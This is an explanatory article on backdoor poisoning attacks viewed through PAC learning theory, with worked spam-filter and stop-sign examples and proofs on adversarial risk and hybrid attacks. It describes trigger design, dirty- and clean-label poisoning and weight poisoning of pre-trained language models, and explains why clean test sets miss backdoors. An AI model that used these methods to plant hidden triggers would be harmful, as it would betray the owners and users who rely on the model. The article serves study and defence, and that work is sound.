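# Backdoor poisoning attacks and the guarantees of learning theory

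## What is a backdoor poisoning attack, and what does learning theory promise?

A backdoor poisoning attack on a machine-learning model has two steps. During training, the attacker corrupts part of the process so that the model links a chosen mark, called the trigger, to a chosen answer. Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to an input and gets that answer, whether or not it is correct. The model works as its owner expects on inputs without the trigger, so the owner has little reason to look for a fault.

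*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) illustrates the idea with a spam filter. A company trains a classifier on emails that its users have labeled "spam" or "not spam". The attacker takes some ordinary spam, adds a small mark to each message (an invisible pixel, or an odd special character), labels the messages "not spam" and slips them into the training data. Most of the training emails are genuine, and from them the classifier learns which wording goes with spam. The doctored messages have spam wording but the opposite label, and the mark sets them apart from other spam, so the classifier learns to associate the mark with "not spam".

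Nobody else uses the mark, so at first the filter catches spam as well as it should and its accuracy figures look fine. When the attacker later sends real spam with the mark, most of it reaches the inbox.

### The two phases

In the first phase, the attacker controls a fraction η of the training set and must choose a trigger and a target label before any model exists. The definitions in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) follow this order. The poisoning attacker may know how the data are generated and what the correct labels are, but cannot know the trained model. The test-time attacker may also know the model and any information saved from the first phase.

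Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the data. In Manoj and Blum's model, the attacker knows the distribution of emails and the rule that labels them correctly, and chooses from a family of permitted patch functions (functions that apply a trigger to an input). The learner sees only samples, and knows the family but not which function the attacker chose. By contrast, the attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) has seen neither the model nor the rest of the training data. Assuming a well-informed attacker strengthens a proof that no backdoor can exist, while assuming an ignorant one strengthens a demonstration that a backdoor works.

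The second phase requires much less of the attacker, who only has to apply the trigger to their own inputs and does not alter the model or read its weights. But according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, backdoor attacks are the only kind that require control of both training data and test data.

### What it is not

An evasion attack happens entirely after training. The attacker looks for a change to the input that causes an untampered model to make a mistake. As Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) explain in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, an evasion attacker takes the weights as given and searches for a trigger that works on them, while a poisoning attacker chooses the trigger and changes the weights so that the trigger works.

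Much of the older work on poisoning aimed to make the model less accurate overall. Chen and colleagues remark that such attacks often assumed control of a large part of the training set, for example 20%. These attacks are also noticeable because they lower accuracy. In instance-targeted poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model gets one chosen test input wrong, such as a single email to a single recipient. The attacker doesn't have to alter the email itself. A backdoor instead works on any message the attacker later marks, including messages written after the poisoning.

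Attacks also differ in how they label the poisoned examples. The spam attack is a dirty-label attack because the marked messages are spam labelled as legitimate, an error that anyone reading them would notice. In a clean-label attack every poisoned example has its correct label, so the attacker has to put the mark on legitimate mail. This is harder because the model can already recognise legitimate mail from its wording, with little reliance on the mark. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), describes the usual solution for images, which is to distort the pictures first so that their natural features are less useful and the model learns to rely on the trigger.

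In the deletion attack described by Diochnos and colleagues, the attacker only removes examples, and every remaining example is genuine and correctly labelled. In the spam case, an attacker could delete every spam message containing some rare word, so that the word appears only in legitimate mail.

### Three ways in

Besides the training data, an attacker can corrupt the randomness of training or the model's weights. Li and colleagues sort the risks by what the user hands over. As the user hands over more, the attacker can do more and the defender can do less. Someone who downloads a dataset risks corrupted data but controls the rest of the process. Someone who rents a training service also hands over the training run, including random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. NIST lists the random number generator among the source code that an attacker might alter.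 Someone who downloads a finished model accepts its weights as given.

Kurita and colleagues tried the weights channel on a spam filter. They gave the victim only a pre-trained language model, which the victim then trained further on clean emails from the Enron collection. The triggers were rare letter strings such as "cf" and "mn", 30 of them inserted into messages that averaged 328 words. With the best version of the attack, 57.8% of triggered spam passed as legitimate, compared with 0.4% for a clean model, and the score on ordinary mail (macro F1, which averages performance over the two classes) was 98.8 instead of 99.0. A cruder method got 97.1% of triggered spam through but lowered the score to 41.0, which any owner would notice. The best attack's result also depended on the attacker having the victim's own dataset. When the attacker used a different spam collection, the success rate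 was 60.5% but the score fell to 68.8. Spam was the hardest of their three tasks to attack, while on film reviews nearly every variant succeeded almost every time.

The theorems of learning theory apply mainly to attacks through the training data, because they describe what a learner can infer from a sample. They do not limit what a supplier can do by setting the model's weights directly.

### The experiments of 2017

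*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers outsourced training, in which a user sends a network design and a dataset to a trainer, gets weights back, and accepts them if accuracy on a private validation set is high enough. The trainer may do anything that passes this check, including adding poisoned examples, changing settings such as the learning rate, or setting weights directly. Ideally, a malicious trainer would add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. But the user has fixed the architecture, so the experiments tested whether a single network could do both jobs.

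Gu and colleagues tested backdoors on handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They ran all 90 attacks that make a network read one digit as another. Error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without poisoned examples, and was sometimes lower. On triggered images, the network failed to give the attacker's chosen digit at most 0.09% of the time. An attack could succeed with poisoned examples making up 10% of the training set.

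They then trained a detector of US traffic signs to read stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever a sticker the size of a Post-it note was present. Depending on the sticker, this worked on 90% to 94% of stop signs. It also worked with a real Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office. Average clean accuracy barely changed, but with one of the three stickers, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which might have made an owner suspicious if they had checked each class separately.

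The detector's backdoor partly survived retraining on clean Swedish signs. Accuracy was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it. Lowering accuracy with the trigger to 45.1% required multiplying the input weights of the trigger-detecting neurons by 20, which also reduced accuracy without it.

Four months later, Chen and colleagues studied an attacker who does not control training. This attacker is an insider who can only add a few images to a face-recognition system's dataset, which contained about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. In the simplest version, the insider adds five slightly noisy copies of one face under another person's name. In all ten trials, the system then identified that face as the other person, and its accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning. In the more ambitious version, the trigger is a pair of sunglasses,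 which anyone can wear, and 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of around 90%.

Fifty-seven in 600,000 is about one in ten thousand, far below the 10% of the digit experiment. This comparison makes the attack look a little more impressive than it is, because with fewer than 500 pictures per person on average, 57 extra ones would make up something like a tenth of the pictures labeled with the target's name.

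The terms "backdoor", "trapdoor" and "trojan" are older than the attacks and mean much the same thing here, though "backdoor" is now the most common. In the 1960s, computer-security writers called a hidden entry point into a system a "trapdoor". In public-key cryptography, that word later came to mean a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret, and "backdoor" replaced it in the security sense. Chen and colleagues chose "backdoor" because the attack resembles a program that works normally until someone types a secret password. Some papers still use "trapdoor attack", as Diochnos and colleagues do for the work of Gu and colleagues. In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) borrowed "trojan" from hardware, where it means a malicious change to a chip that makes it misbehave only under rare conditions.

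### What PAC learning guarantees

A filter can pass every ordinary test and still have a backdoor. This does not contradict learning theory, as the exact statement of its guarantee shows.

Let D be the data distribution, the source from which inputs such as emails come. The true concept c is the function that gives each input its correct label. The learner receives m examples, each an input x with its label c(x), and outputs a hypothesis h from some class of candidates H. The risk of h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input:

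Risk(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D.

The learner cannot compute this, since it does not know D or c. It can instead count mistakes on the training set and choose a hypothesis that makes the fewest, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

Leslie Valiant proposed the standard criterion of success in 1984. A learner is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, for every concept in the family and every distribution D, its hypothesis has risk at most ε with probability at least 1−δ over the training sample. The setting is realizable if some hypothesis in H is always right.

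How many examples ERM needs depends on how flexible H is, and the measure of flexibility is the VC dimension d: the size of the largest set of inputs that H can label in every possible way. A linear filter that adds up weighted counts of 99 words and compares the total with a threshold has d = 100. In the realizable case a sufficient number of examples is

m = O((d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε),

a bound that *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) credits to Blumer and colleagues (1989).

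The reasoning is easiest to follow when H is finite, with N members. A hypothesis is bad if its risk is above ε. It mislabels a random example with probability greater than ε, so it labels m independent examples correctly with probability less than (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any bad hypothesis labels the whole sample correctly is therefore below N·e^(−εm), which is at most δ once m reaches (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε. With probability at least 1−δ, then, every hypothesis that makes no mistakes on the sample has risk at most ε. For infinite classes, the VC dimension takes the place of ln N, because a class of dimension d can label m points in only about m^d ways, far fewer than the 2^m possible ones.

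Suppose the company wants the filter with d = 100 to have at most 1% error with 95% confidence. Then ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and with natural logarithms the expression is (100 × 4.6 + 3.0)/0.01, or roughly 46,000 emails, times a constant that the O-notation hides. The total depends much more on the required accuracy than on the required confidence. Halving ε more than doubles it, while making δ a hundred times smaller adds about 1%.

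Some learners need slightly fewer examples. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015), Steve Hanneke removed the log(1/ε) factor with a specially designed algorithm, so the number of examples required matches a known lower bound, up to constants.

The agnostic setting drops the assumption that some hypothesis in H is always right. The learner is then guaranteed only to come within ε of the error of the best hypothesis in H, and it needs more examples, because the bound has ε² in the denominator instead of ε. For the same filter, that means about a million emails, again up to a constant.

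### The two premises

The guarantee assumes that the training examples are independent draws from D and that the inputs the model receives later also come from D. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) states the first assumption as a condition of the theorem, which requires an independent, identically distributed sample from D, labelled by the true concept. The argument above relies on this assumption when it multiplies (1−ε) by itself m times. The second assumption is part of the definition of risk, which is a probability under D. Agnostic learning allows labels that no hypothesis in the class fits perfectly, but it still requires independent training examples from the distribution on which the model is judged.

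A backdoor attack breaks the first premise during training. Suppose 460 of the 46,000 emails are spam that carries the mark and is labelled "not spam". These emails are not draws from D with correct labels. The true concept, which has risk zero, now makes 460 mistakes on the training set. If H contains a hypothesis that fits the other emails and also labels marked spam "not spam", that hypothesis makes no mistakes on the training set, so ERM ranks it above the true concept.

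The bound even works in the attacker's favour. Marked spam messages are random draws too, from a distribution of the attacker's making, and a learner that fits enough of them will generalise to new ones. Manoj and Blum prove a theorem of this kind, in which the number of poisoned examples needed has the same form as the number of clean ones: VC dimension plus log(1/δ), divided by the error allowed. Nor does the clean accuracy have to suffer. The honest emails are still an independent sample from D, the backdoored hypothesis fits all of them, and if there are enough of them its risk under D is low, exactly as the theorem says. (This holds when the attacker only adds examples. If the attacker can also delete, the honest remainder is no longer a random sample.)

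The second premise fails when the attacker sends the marked spam, because those messages come from a source other than D. If the mark has probability zero under D, a hypothesis can classify marked messages in any way without changing its risk. The theorem does not cover these messages, so errors on them do not contradict it. The definition of risk also does not settle whether a wrong answer on an altered input should count as an error on the altered input or on the original.

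A held-out test set, the usual safeguard, does not help verify either premise. It fairly measures the risk of h under D however h was produced, but a good score does not show that the training examples had not been tampered with. As for the test inputs, Liu and colleagues point out that a buyer can test a model only on legitimate data, while the triggers come from a distribution that the buyer does not know. More clean test data hardly helps. If one ordinary email in a million contains the mark, a test set of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including at least one. If it did include one and the filter let it through, the company would see one error in a test where it expects up to 100.

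## What counts as an error when the attacker changes the test input?

Suppose a spammer rewrites a message until it is no longer spam, and the filter lets it through. The filter's answer is right for the message it received but wrong for the original. Ordinary risk avoids this problem because it compares the prediction h(x) with the true label c(x) at the same input x. Once an attacker has changed x to x̃, there are two true labels, c(x) and c(x̃), and papers differ over which one the prediction should match.

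The error-region risk uses the true label of the altered input:

Error-region risk = Pr[h(x̃) ≠ c(x̃)], with x drawn from D.

The error region is the set of inputs on which h and c disagree, and the attacker succeeds by moving x into it. The corrupted-input risk uses the true label of the original:

Corrupted-input risk = Pr[h(x̃) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D.

In an evasion attack, the attacker can usually choose any x̃ within some distance b of x. Each risk is then the probability that at least one input within that distance counts as an error. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the two measures "exact in the ball" and "constant in the ball" risk, while *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) calls the corresponding losses "true label" and "stability" loss.

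Experiments on backdoors usually report a different number, the attack success rate. If patch is the function that applies the trigger and t is the attacker's target label, then

Attack success rate = Pr[h(patch(x)) = t | c(x) ≠ t].

This measure covers only inputs whose true label is not t, and only the answer t counts as a success. If the attacker wants stop signs read as speed-limit signs, a stop sign read as a yield sign is a mistake by the model but not a success for the attacker. The survey by Li and colleagues also defines a "backdoor risk", the probability that a triggered input does not get the attacker's label, so a low value is bad for the model's owner.

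### An example in two dimensions

Let each input from D have two coordinates, with x₁ uniform on [−1, 1] and x₂ = 0. The true concept is c = sign(x₁) and the learned hypothesis is h = sign(x₁ + 2x₂). In the spam filter, x₁ might measure how legitimate the wording is, with negative values for spam, and x₂ might indicate a mark that ordinary mail never carries. Because x₂ = 0, h and c agree on every input from D, so h has zero ordinary risk.

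A spam message has x₁ < 0. Adding (0, 1) marks the message without changing its wording, so the true label is still −1. But h computes x₁ + 2, which is at least 1, so it outputs +1, which is an error under both measures.

Adding (1.5, 0) changes the message's wording without adding a mark. The first coordinate is now at least 0.5, so the true label changes to +1, and h also outputs +1. This prediction matches the altered message's true label but not the original's, so only the corrupted-input risk counts it as an error.

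Adding (1.5, −1) also makes the true label +1, but h now computes x₁ + 1.5 − 2, or x₁ − 0.5, which is negative, so it outputs −1. That output is wrong for the altered message but matches the label of the original, so only the error-region risk counts this as an error.

The table gives the three measures for an attacker who makes the same change to every input from D, including legitimate mail, and whose target label is +1.

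| Change added to x | Error-region risk | Corrupted-input risk | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| (1.5, 0) | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| (1.5, −1) | 75% | 25% | 0% |

In the last row, the 25% comes from legitimate messages with x₁ below 0.5, which h now labels −1. Neither risk is an upper bound on the other.

In the middle row, the attack success rate is 100% even though h labels every message it receives correctly, and the true concept would also get 100%. A high success rate is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if the trigger doesn't change the true label, or if a clean model scores lower on the same inputs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) makes the second check by computing the success rate for both the backdoored model and a clean one on the same triggered samples, and uses the difference to measure the backdoor's effect.

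### The argument for the error region

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions of error then in use by what they compare h(x̃) with. Some papers used h(x) rather than c(x̃) or c(x), so any change of prediction counted as a success for the attacker. That definition requires no true labels, but a hypothesis that gives every input the same label makes no errors under it. Balcan and colleagues also raise this problem about certificates of robustness.

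They argue for the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three under which a successful attack always produces a misclassified input. They accept that error-region and corrupted-input risk are equal if small changes never alter the true label. If h is also right on every unaltered input, prediction-change risk is the same too. They give images that look alike to people as a case where the first condition is reasonable.

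One experiment tested how far apart the measures can be for monotone conjunctions, which are functions of on/off bits that output 1 only if every bit in some chosen set is on. The learner started with the conjunction of all 100 bits and dropped a bit whenever it saw a positive example with that bit off. It received 7,232 random examples, enough to guarantee an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

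Suppose the true conjunction has 20 bits. A random input satisfies it about once in a million times, so the learner almost never sees a positive example and keeps all 100 bits in its hypothesis h. Its ordinary error is still below one in ten thousand, since nearly every input is negative. But h looks five times as robust under the corrupted-input definition as under the error-region definition. Under the corrupted-input definition, an attacker must flip about 50 bits on average, because h outputs 1 only when every bit is on and about half are off. Under the error-region definition, about 10 flips are enough, because switching on the missing bits among the 20 that matter changes the true label to 1 while h still outputs 0.

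The size of the gap depends on the learner. With a second algorithm, which keeps its conjunctions short, the measures were nearly equal for targets of 20 bits or more.

The corrupted-input risk has nevertheless been the more common choice in learning theory. In their 2019 paper on PAC learning, Diochnos and colleagues list Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015) and Madry and colleagues (2017) among its users, and write that all earlier work proving PAC guarantees against test-time changes used it too. Part of its appeal is that anyone with h and a labelled example (x, c(x)) can check whether a given x̃ is an error. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) object that an x̃ counted as an error may be correctly classified, though they too expect the definitions to coincide in natural settings such as image classification.

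Even for images, whether the original label stays correct depends on the size of the change. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) reproduces handwritten digits in which altering 4.5% of the pixels changes what the digit is.

### Perfect hypotheses and realizability

If h = c, the error region is empty, so the attacker cannot move x into it, and the error-region risk is zero however large the change. The corrupted-input risk of the same hypothesis can still be large.

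In the two-dimensional example, if the attacker can move an input by up to 0.1, every message with x₁ between −0.1 and 0.1 can cross the boundary at zero, so the true concept has a corrupted-input risk of 10%. No other hypothesis does better. For any a between 0 and 0.2, the attacker can move a spam message at −a and a legitimate one at 0.2 − a to the point halfway between them. Any label a hypothesis gives that point is wrong for one of the two messages. These pairs include all the spam between −0.2 and 0 and all the legitimate mail between 0 and 0.2. Each of these groups is 10% of D, so every hypothesis has a corrupted-input risk of at least 10%.

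The true concept can even have a higher corrupted-input risk than a useless hypothesis. With a budget of 0.7, its risk is 70%, while a filter that labels everything "spam" has a risk of 50%. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* describes the extreme case, in which the attacker can turn any input into any other. A constant function then minimizes corrupted-input risk, while the true concept minimizes error-region risk. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the attacker can flip only a single bit. A parity function outputs whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even, so flipping any one of those bits changes the true label. The true concept therefore has a corrupted-input risk of 100%.

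If a problem is realizable without an attack, it remains realizable under error-region risk, because the hypothesis that was always right is still always right. The best error-region risk is then zero, so the agnostic guarantee of coming within ε of the best hypothesis means a risk of at most ε. Diochnos and colleagues use this to extend their 2019 impossibility theorem, which concerns poisoning followed by a test-time attack, to agnostic learners. Under corrupted-input risk, there may be no good hypothesis left, so a learner can match the best one and still be wrong about a large share of altered inputs. Diochnos and colleagues point out that it is often unclear how good the best hypothesis is.

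Even if a zero-risk hypothesis exists, the learner may be unable to find it. Gourdeau and colleagues prove this with two concepts on strings of bits. The concept c₁ outputs the first bit, and c₂ outputs the second. Under D the first two bits are always equal, so every training set fits both concepts. When the attacker flips one of these bits, c₁ and c₂ disagree on the changed string, so any hypothesis must disagree with one of them there. Its error-region risks against c₁ and c₂ therefore add up to at least 1. If a coin toss decides which concept is true, the learner's expected error-region risk is at least 50%, no matter how many examples it sees, although its ordinary risk can be zero.

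The spam example has the same structure. The classifiers sign(x₁) and sign(x₁ + 2x₂) agree on clean data, where x₂ is zero, and can differ only when x₂ is nonzero.

Suggala and colleagues propose a compromise between the two measures. They compare the model with a reference classifier, such as human vision, and count a change as adversarial only if the reference gives x and x̃ the same label and the model classifies x correctly but x̃ incorrectly. They prove that when the reference is the best possible classifier, robustness under this definition never conflicts with ordinary accuracy. Under corrupted-input risk, robustness and accuracy conflict unless some best possible classifier has a margin, meaning that its label for a real input stays the same under any change the attacker can make.

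They illustrated the condition with 100,000 points in two squares, each at least 1 from the boundary, and labels so noisy that no classifier could get below 30% error. Linear classifiers trained to keep both ordinary and corrupted-input risk low had an ordinary error of 30% for attacks of size up to 1. For larger attacks, the error could be higher.

### Triggers that preserve the label

For backdoors, restricting the trigger can settle much of this dispute. Manoj and Blum call a patch function fully consistent with c if c(patch(x)) = c(x) for every possible x. It is 1−β consistent on D if this equality holds with probability 1−β when x comes from D. Their theorems use patches with β = 0, which can change labels only on a set of inputs that has probability zero under D.

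In the example, adding (0, 1) is fully consistent because c depends only on x₁. For any linear classifier, a shift along the decision boundary is fully consistent. Adding (1.5, 0) turns all spam into legitimate mail and doesn't change the label of legitimate mail, so β = 1/2. A patch can also have β = 0 without being fully consistent. If no real message has x₁ between −0.2 and 0.2, for example, adding (0.1, 1) preserves the label of every message that occurs, but it would change the label of one at (−0.05, 0).

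Whether a trigger preserves labels depends on the task. A Post-it note on a stop sign preserves the label, and so does a meaningless string like "cf" in a film review. A trigger phrase such as "but I loved it" might not, because it changes what the reviewer says about the film.

If the trigger preserves labels and the attack succeeds on x, then h(patch(x)) = t, while c(patch(x)) = c(x) ≠ t. The triggered input is therefore in the error region and counts as an error under both measures. Diochnos and colleagues study hybrid attacks, in which poisoning comes before an evasion attack. They describe these as reminiscent of trapdoor attacks, but with a test phase that uses the error-region definition. For label-preserving triggers, that difference is small. The more important differences between backdoor and hybrid attacks are when the attacker chooses the change, what the attacker wants from it,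 and where the error region is.

### How a backdoor differs from a worst-case change

An attacker who has to fix the trigger before training is more limited than one who can tailor the change to each message. In the example, the nearest point of the error region is |x₁|/√5 away from a message at x₁, so an attacker who tailors the change needs to move a message only about 0.22 on average and never much more than 0.45, and can do this to both spam and legitimate mail. A single fixed shift that works on all spam has to be longer than 0.5, and it doesn't cause errors on legitimate mail, which needs a shift in the opposite direction.

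Some attacks fall between adversarial examples and backdoors. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that fools a model on many inputs, but as Li and colleagues point out, the attacker has to compute it from the trained model's outputs, whereas a backdoor attacker already knows the trigger. Some backdoors use a different trigger for each input. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call these triggers dynamic in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences. These triggers still fit the definition of a patch function, since patch(x) may depend on x.

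The backdoor attacker also wants a particular label, while both risks count any wrong label. The success rate can be much higher than the risk because it leaves out inputs in the target class. Manoj and Blum assume that each of two classes makes up at least 1/50 of the data. If the non-target class makes up exactly 1/50, a label-preserving trigger could work on every input from that class and still give a risk of only 2%, provided it causes no other errors.

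Evasion theory normally limits the distance between x and x̃. Backdoors don't need such a limit. Manoj and Blum allow a trigger to be visible as long as it is innocuous. For example, people can easily see a sticker on a stop sign, but they still know what the sign means.

The last difference concerns the data distribution. Results on evasion such as those of Mahloujifar and colleagues start from a classifier that already errs on some fraction of D, and show that small changes can move almost any input into the region where it errs. The backdoored filter has no such initial error. Its error region lies entirely off the line x₂ = 0 and has probability zero under D, so a theorem that needs a positive starting error does not apply to it. (Whether training would actually produce this h, instead of c, depends on the hypothesis class and the poison.)

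### Scoring backdoors in experiments

An experimenter who adds a trigger to a test image knows the original image's label, so experiments generally use that label, c(x). *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports "poisoned accuracy", the share of triggered inputs that still get their original, correct label. This is one minus the corrupted-input risk for that trigger, measured on the test set. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, reports a similar measure called robust accuracy, and *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) reports "recovery accuracy". Both also report the attack success rate.

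With two classes, recovery accuracy would add nothing to the attack success rate, because a triggered input from outside the target class gets either the target label or the right one. With more classes, a defence can lower the success rate without restoring the right label. If it makes the model read every triggered stop sign as a yield sign, the success rate for the speed-limit target falls to zero, but the car still doesn't stop. Recovery accuracy would also be zero, which would show that the defence had failed.

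The measured success rate also depends on which test inputs are counted. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* leaves out images that already belong to the target class, as the formula above requires. Abad and colleagues define the rate more loosely, as the number of backdoor activations divided by the number of triggered inputs. If an experimenter also counted target-class images, and there were ten equally common classes, the attack would appear to succeed 10% of the time even on a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor.

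### Which measure suits which problem

Corrupted-input risk fits tasks where the altered input is a damaged copy and the user wants to know about the original. For example, a speech recogniser on a noisy telephone line should report what the caller said, even if the noise made one word sound like another. Error-region risk fits tasks where the altered input itself should be judged. A spam filter, for instance, should let a message through if the spammer has rewritten it into a harmless one.

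In some cases, what counts as an error depends on what the change to the input represents. Balcan and colleagues consider loan decisions, where only applicants who should be refused have a reason to change anything. Their measure therefore ignores changes by other applicants, much as the attack success rate ignores inputs already in the target class. It also compares the decision with the applicant's label before the change. This comparison is right for someone who misstates their income. But if someone pays off their debts before applying, their true label may have changed, and the error-region measure seems fairer.

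The main objection to error-region risk is that c(x̃) may be unknown or may not exist. Gourdeau and colleagues, who prefer this measure, concede that computing it requires knowledge of the true concept outside the training set, for example from an expert who will label any input on request. An expert might not help with some inputs, such as an image halfway between a 4 and a 9. The 2018 paper by Diochnos and colleagues mentions work on images so confusing that "I do not know" is a plausible human answer. They reply that defining risk is separate from estimating it, so one can define risk by c(x̃) and use the other measures as approximations. This reply works when a correct label exists but nobody has collected it, but it is less convincing when there is no correct label.

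The objection mostly does not apply to backdoors, because the only strange inputs on which c must be defined are those with the trigger. Their correct label is usually obvious, since the attacker chose a trigger that does not affect it.

A learner could also abstain where the data do not determine the label. Balcan and colleagues design one that guarantees a prediction only where all hypotheses that fit the training data agree. Given clean data from the two-dimensional example and linear classifiers through the origin, it would abstain on every input with x₂ ≠ 0, including all marked spam. But the guarantee assumes that the true concept labelled the training set. If the attacker adds marked spam labelled +1, at points (x₁, 1) with x₁ down to nearly −1, every linear classifier that fits both the clean and the poisoned examples labels almost all marked spam +1. The learner would then guarantee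 the wrong label for those inputs.

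## Can poisoning before a test-time attack make a learnable problem unlearnable?

Poisoning before a test-time attack can make a learnable problem unlearnable if failure is measured by error-region risk. Diochnos and colleagues proved this in a 2019 paper for several standard problems, including learning a linear classifier from Gaussian data. The attacker deletes a tiny fraction of the training examples and later makes small changes to the test inputs. No learner succeeds against this attacker, however many examples it receives, although a moderate number would be enough without the attack.

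The deletions leave the learned hypothesis with a very small error region. In many high-dimensional spaces, even a very small region is close to nearly every input, so the test-time attacker can reach it.

### Hybrid attacks

A hybrid attack is a pair of attackers (A₁, A₂). The poisoning attacker A₁ turns the training set S into a corrupted set S̃ and saves information, called the state. The learner trains on S̃ and outputs h. The evasion attacker A₂ then uses the state to change a test input x into x̃. Both attackers may know D and c, but only A₂ knows h. In the theorem, A₁ may only delete examples, up to a fraction η of them, and A₂ may move x by at most a distance b.

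A problem is PAC learnable under a set of hybrid attacks if some learner has a sample size m(ε, δ, n), where n is the dimension of the data, such that for every concept, every distribution and every attack in the set,

Pr[error-region risk of h under A₂ > ε] ≤ δ.

The probability is over the clean sample and any random choices. This definition reduces to learning under evasion attacks if A₁ does nothing, and to learning under poisoning if A₂ does nothing.

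*Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning under Evasion and Hybrid Attacks*, a later version of the paper by Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, describes backdoor attacks as special forms of hybrid attack. In a backdoor attack, the state would contain the trigger. But the proof does not use the state, because A₂ can find where h is wrong by comparing it with c.

### Deleting the evidence

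The attack starts from two concepts, c₁ and c₂, that disagree only on a set Δ containing a small fraction γ of inputs. Many classes contain such pairs for almost any γ. For example, two half-spaces through the origin (linear classifiers without a constant term) disagree on a fraction of Gaussian inputs equal to the angle between them divided by 180°, so an angle of 0.00018° gives γ = 10⁻⁶. For monotone conjunctions on random bits, c₁ could require the first 19 bits to be on and c₂ the first 20. They disagree only when the first 19 are on and the 20th is off, which happens about once in a million inputs.

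Suppose the true concept is one of the two. A₁ deletes every example in Δ. Both concepts label the remaining examples the same way, so the learner cannot tell which one is true. More data doesn't help, because A₁ also deletes any new examples in Δ. The two-bit problem of Gourdeau and colleagues in the previous section has the same structure, except that its distribution never produces the informative inputs.

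As in that problem, any label that h gives an input in Δ is wrong for one of the two concepts, so the error region of h against at least one of them has probability at least γ/2. This holds for every S̃, so for at least one of the concepts, the learner has an error region this large at least half the time, which exceeds the theorem's δ = 0.49.

After these deletions, the remaining examples are independent draws from D restricted to inputs outside Δ, so a PAC learner still has an ordinary risk of at most ε + γ. As with a rare trigger, a clean test set is unlikely to reveal the problem.

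The argument shows only that every learner fails on some concept, not that every concept is unlearnable. For example, a learner that always preferred c₁ would be right whenever c₁ was true. But Diochnos and colleagues extend the result to at least half of all concepts in classes such as half-spaces, where every concept has a close neighbour.

### Why a tiny region is close to almost everything

The next step relies on concentration of measure. In a concentrated space, any set that contains at least half the probability is close to almost all the rest. The concentration function α(b) measures this: it is the largest probability that can lie more than b away from such a set. A normal Lévy family is a sequence of spaces, one for each dimension n, in which

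α(b) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂b²/n)

for some constants k₁ and k₂. The scaling here makes a typical input about n long, so a distance of a few times √n, a small fraction of the length, already covers nearly everything. Examples include Gaussian inputs, points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, and strings of independent bits when distance is the number of bits that differ.

The error region E may have a probability of only γ/2, far less than half, so Mahloujifar and colleagues expand it twice. They first show that if E has probability greater than α(b₁), then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of E. Otherwise, the inputs farther than b₁ from E would make up at least half of the space, and by concentration, all but α(b₁) of the space would lie within b₁ of those far inputs. Since E has probability greater than α(b₁), some point of E would then be within b₁ of a far input, which is a contradiction.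 Because the expanded region contains more than half of the space, concentration applies to it, and expanding it by a further b₂ covers all but α(b₂).

For a normal Lévy family, an attacker who starts from an error region of probability γ/2 and wants to reach it from all but a fraction β of inputs needs a budget of at most

b = √(n/k₂) · (√ln(2k₁/γ) + √ln(k₁/β)).

For fixed β this is of order √(n log(1/γ)). With β = 0.01, the error-region risk is at least 99%, so the learner fails even the very weak requirement of ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.49. (If h may answer at random, the theorem uses ε = 0.49 instead, since a coin toss is right half the time.)

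The poisoned fraction can be tiny. Diochnos and colleagues consider a class with VC dimension at most n and an attacker who may corrupt only 1/n¹⁰ of the training set. Then log(1/γ) grows like log n, so the test-time budget is slightly more than √n. The theorem in the paper's first version gave this budget as O(√n), and the later version corrects it to allow for logarithmic factors.

### Gaussian inputs in 10,000 dimensions

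If each input has 10,000 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its typical length is √10,000 = 100. If γ = 10⁻⁶, the learner's error region has probability at least 5 × 10⁻⁷.

For Gaussian inputs, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a sharper result than the general bound. As Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, state it, if a region has probability p, then the share of inputs within distance s of it is at least

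Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The share is exactly this when the region is a half-space, the shape that expands most slowly.

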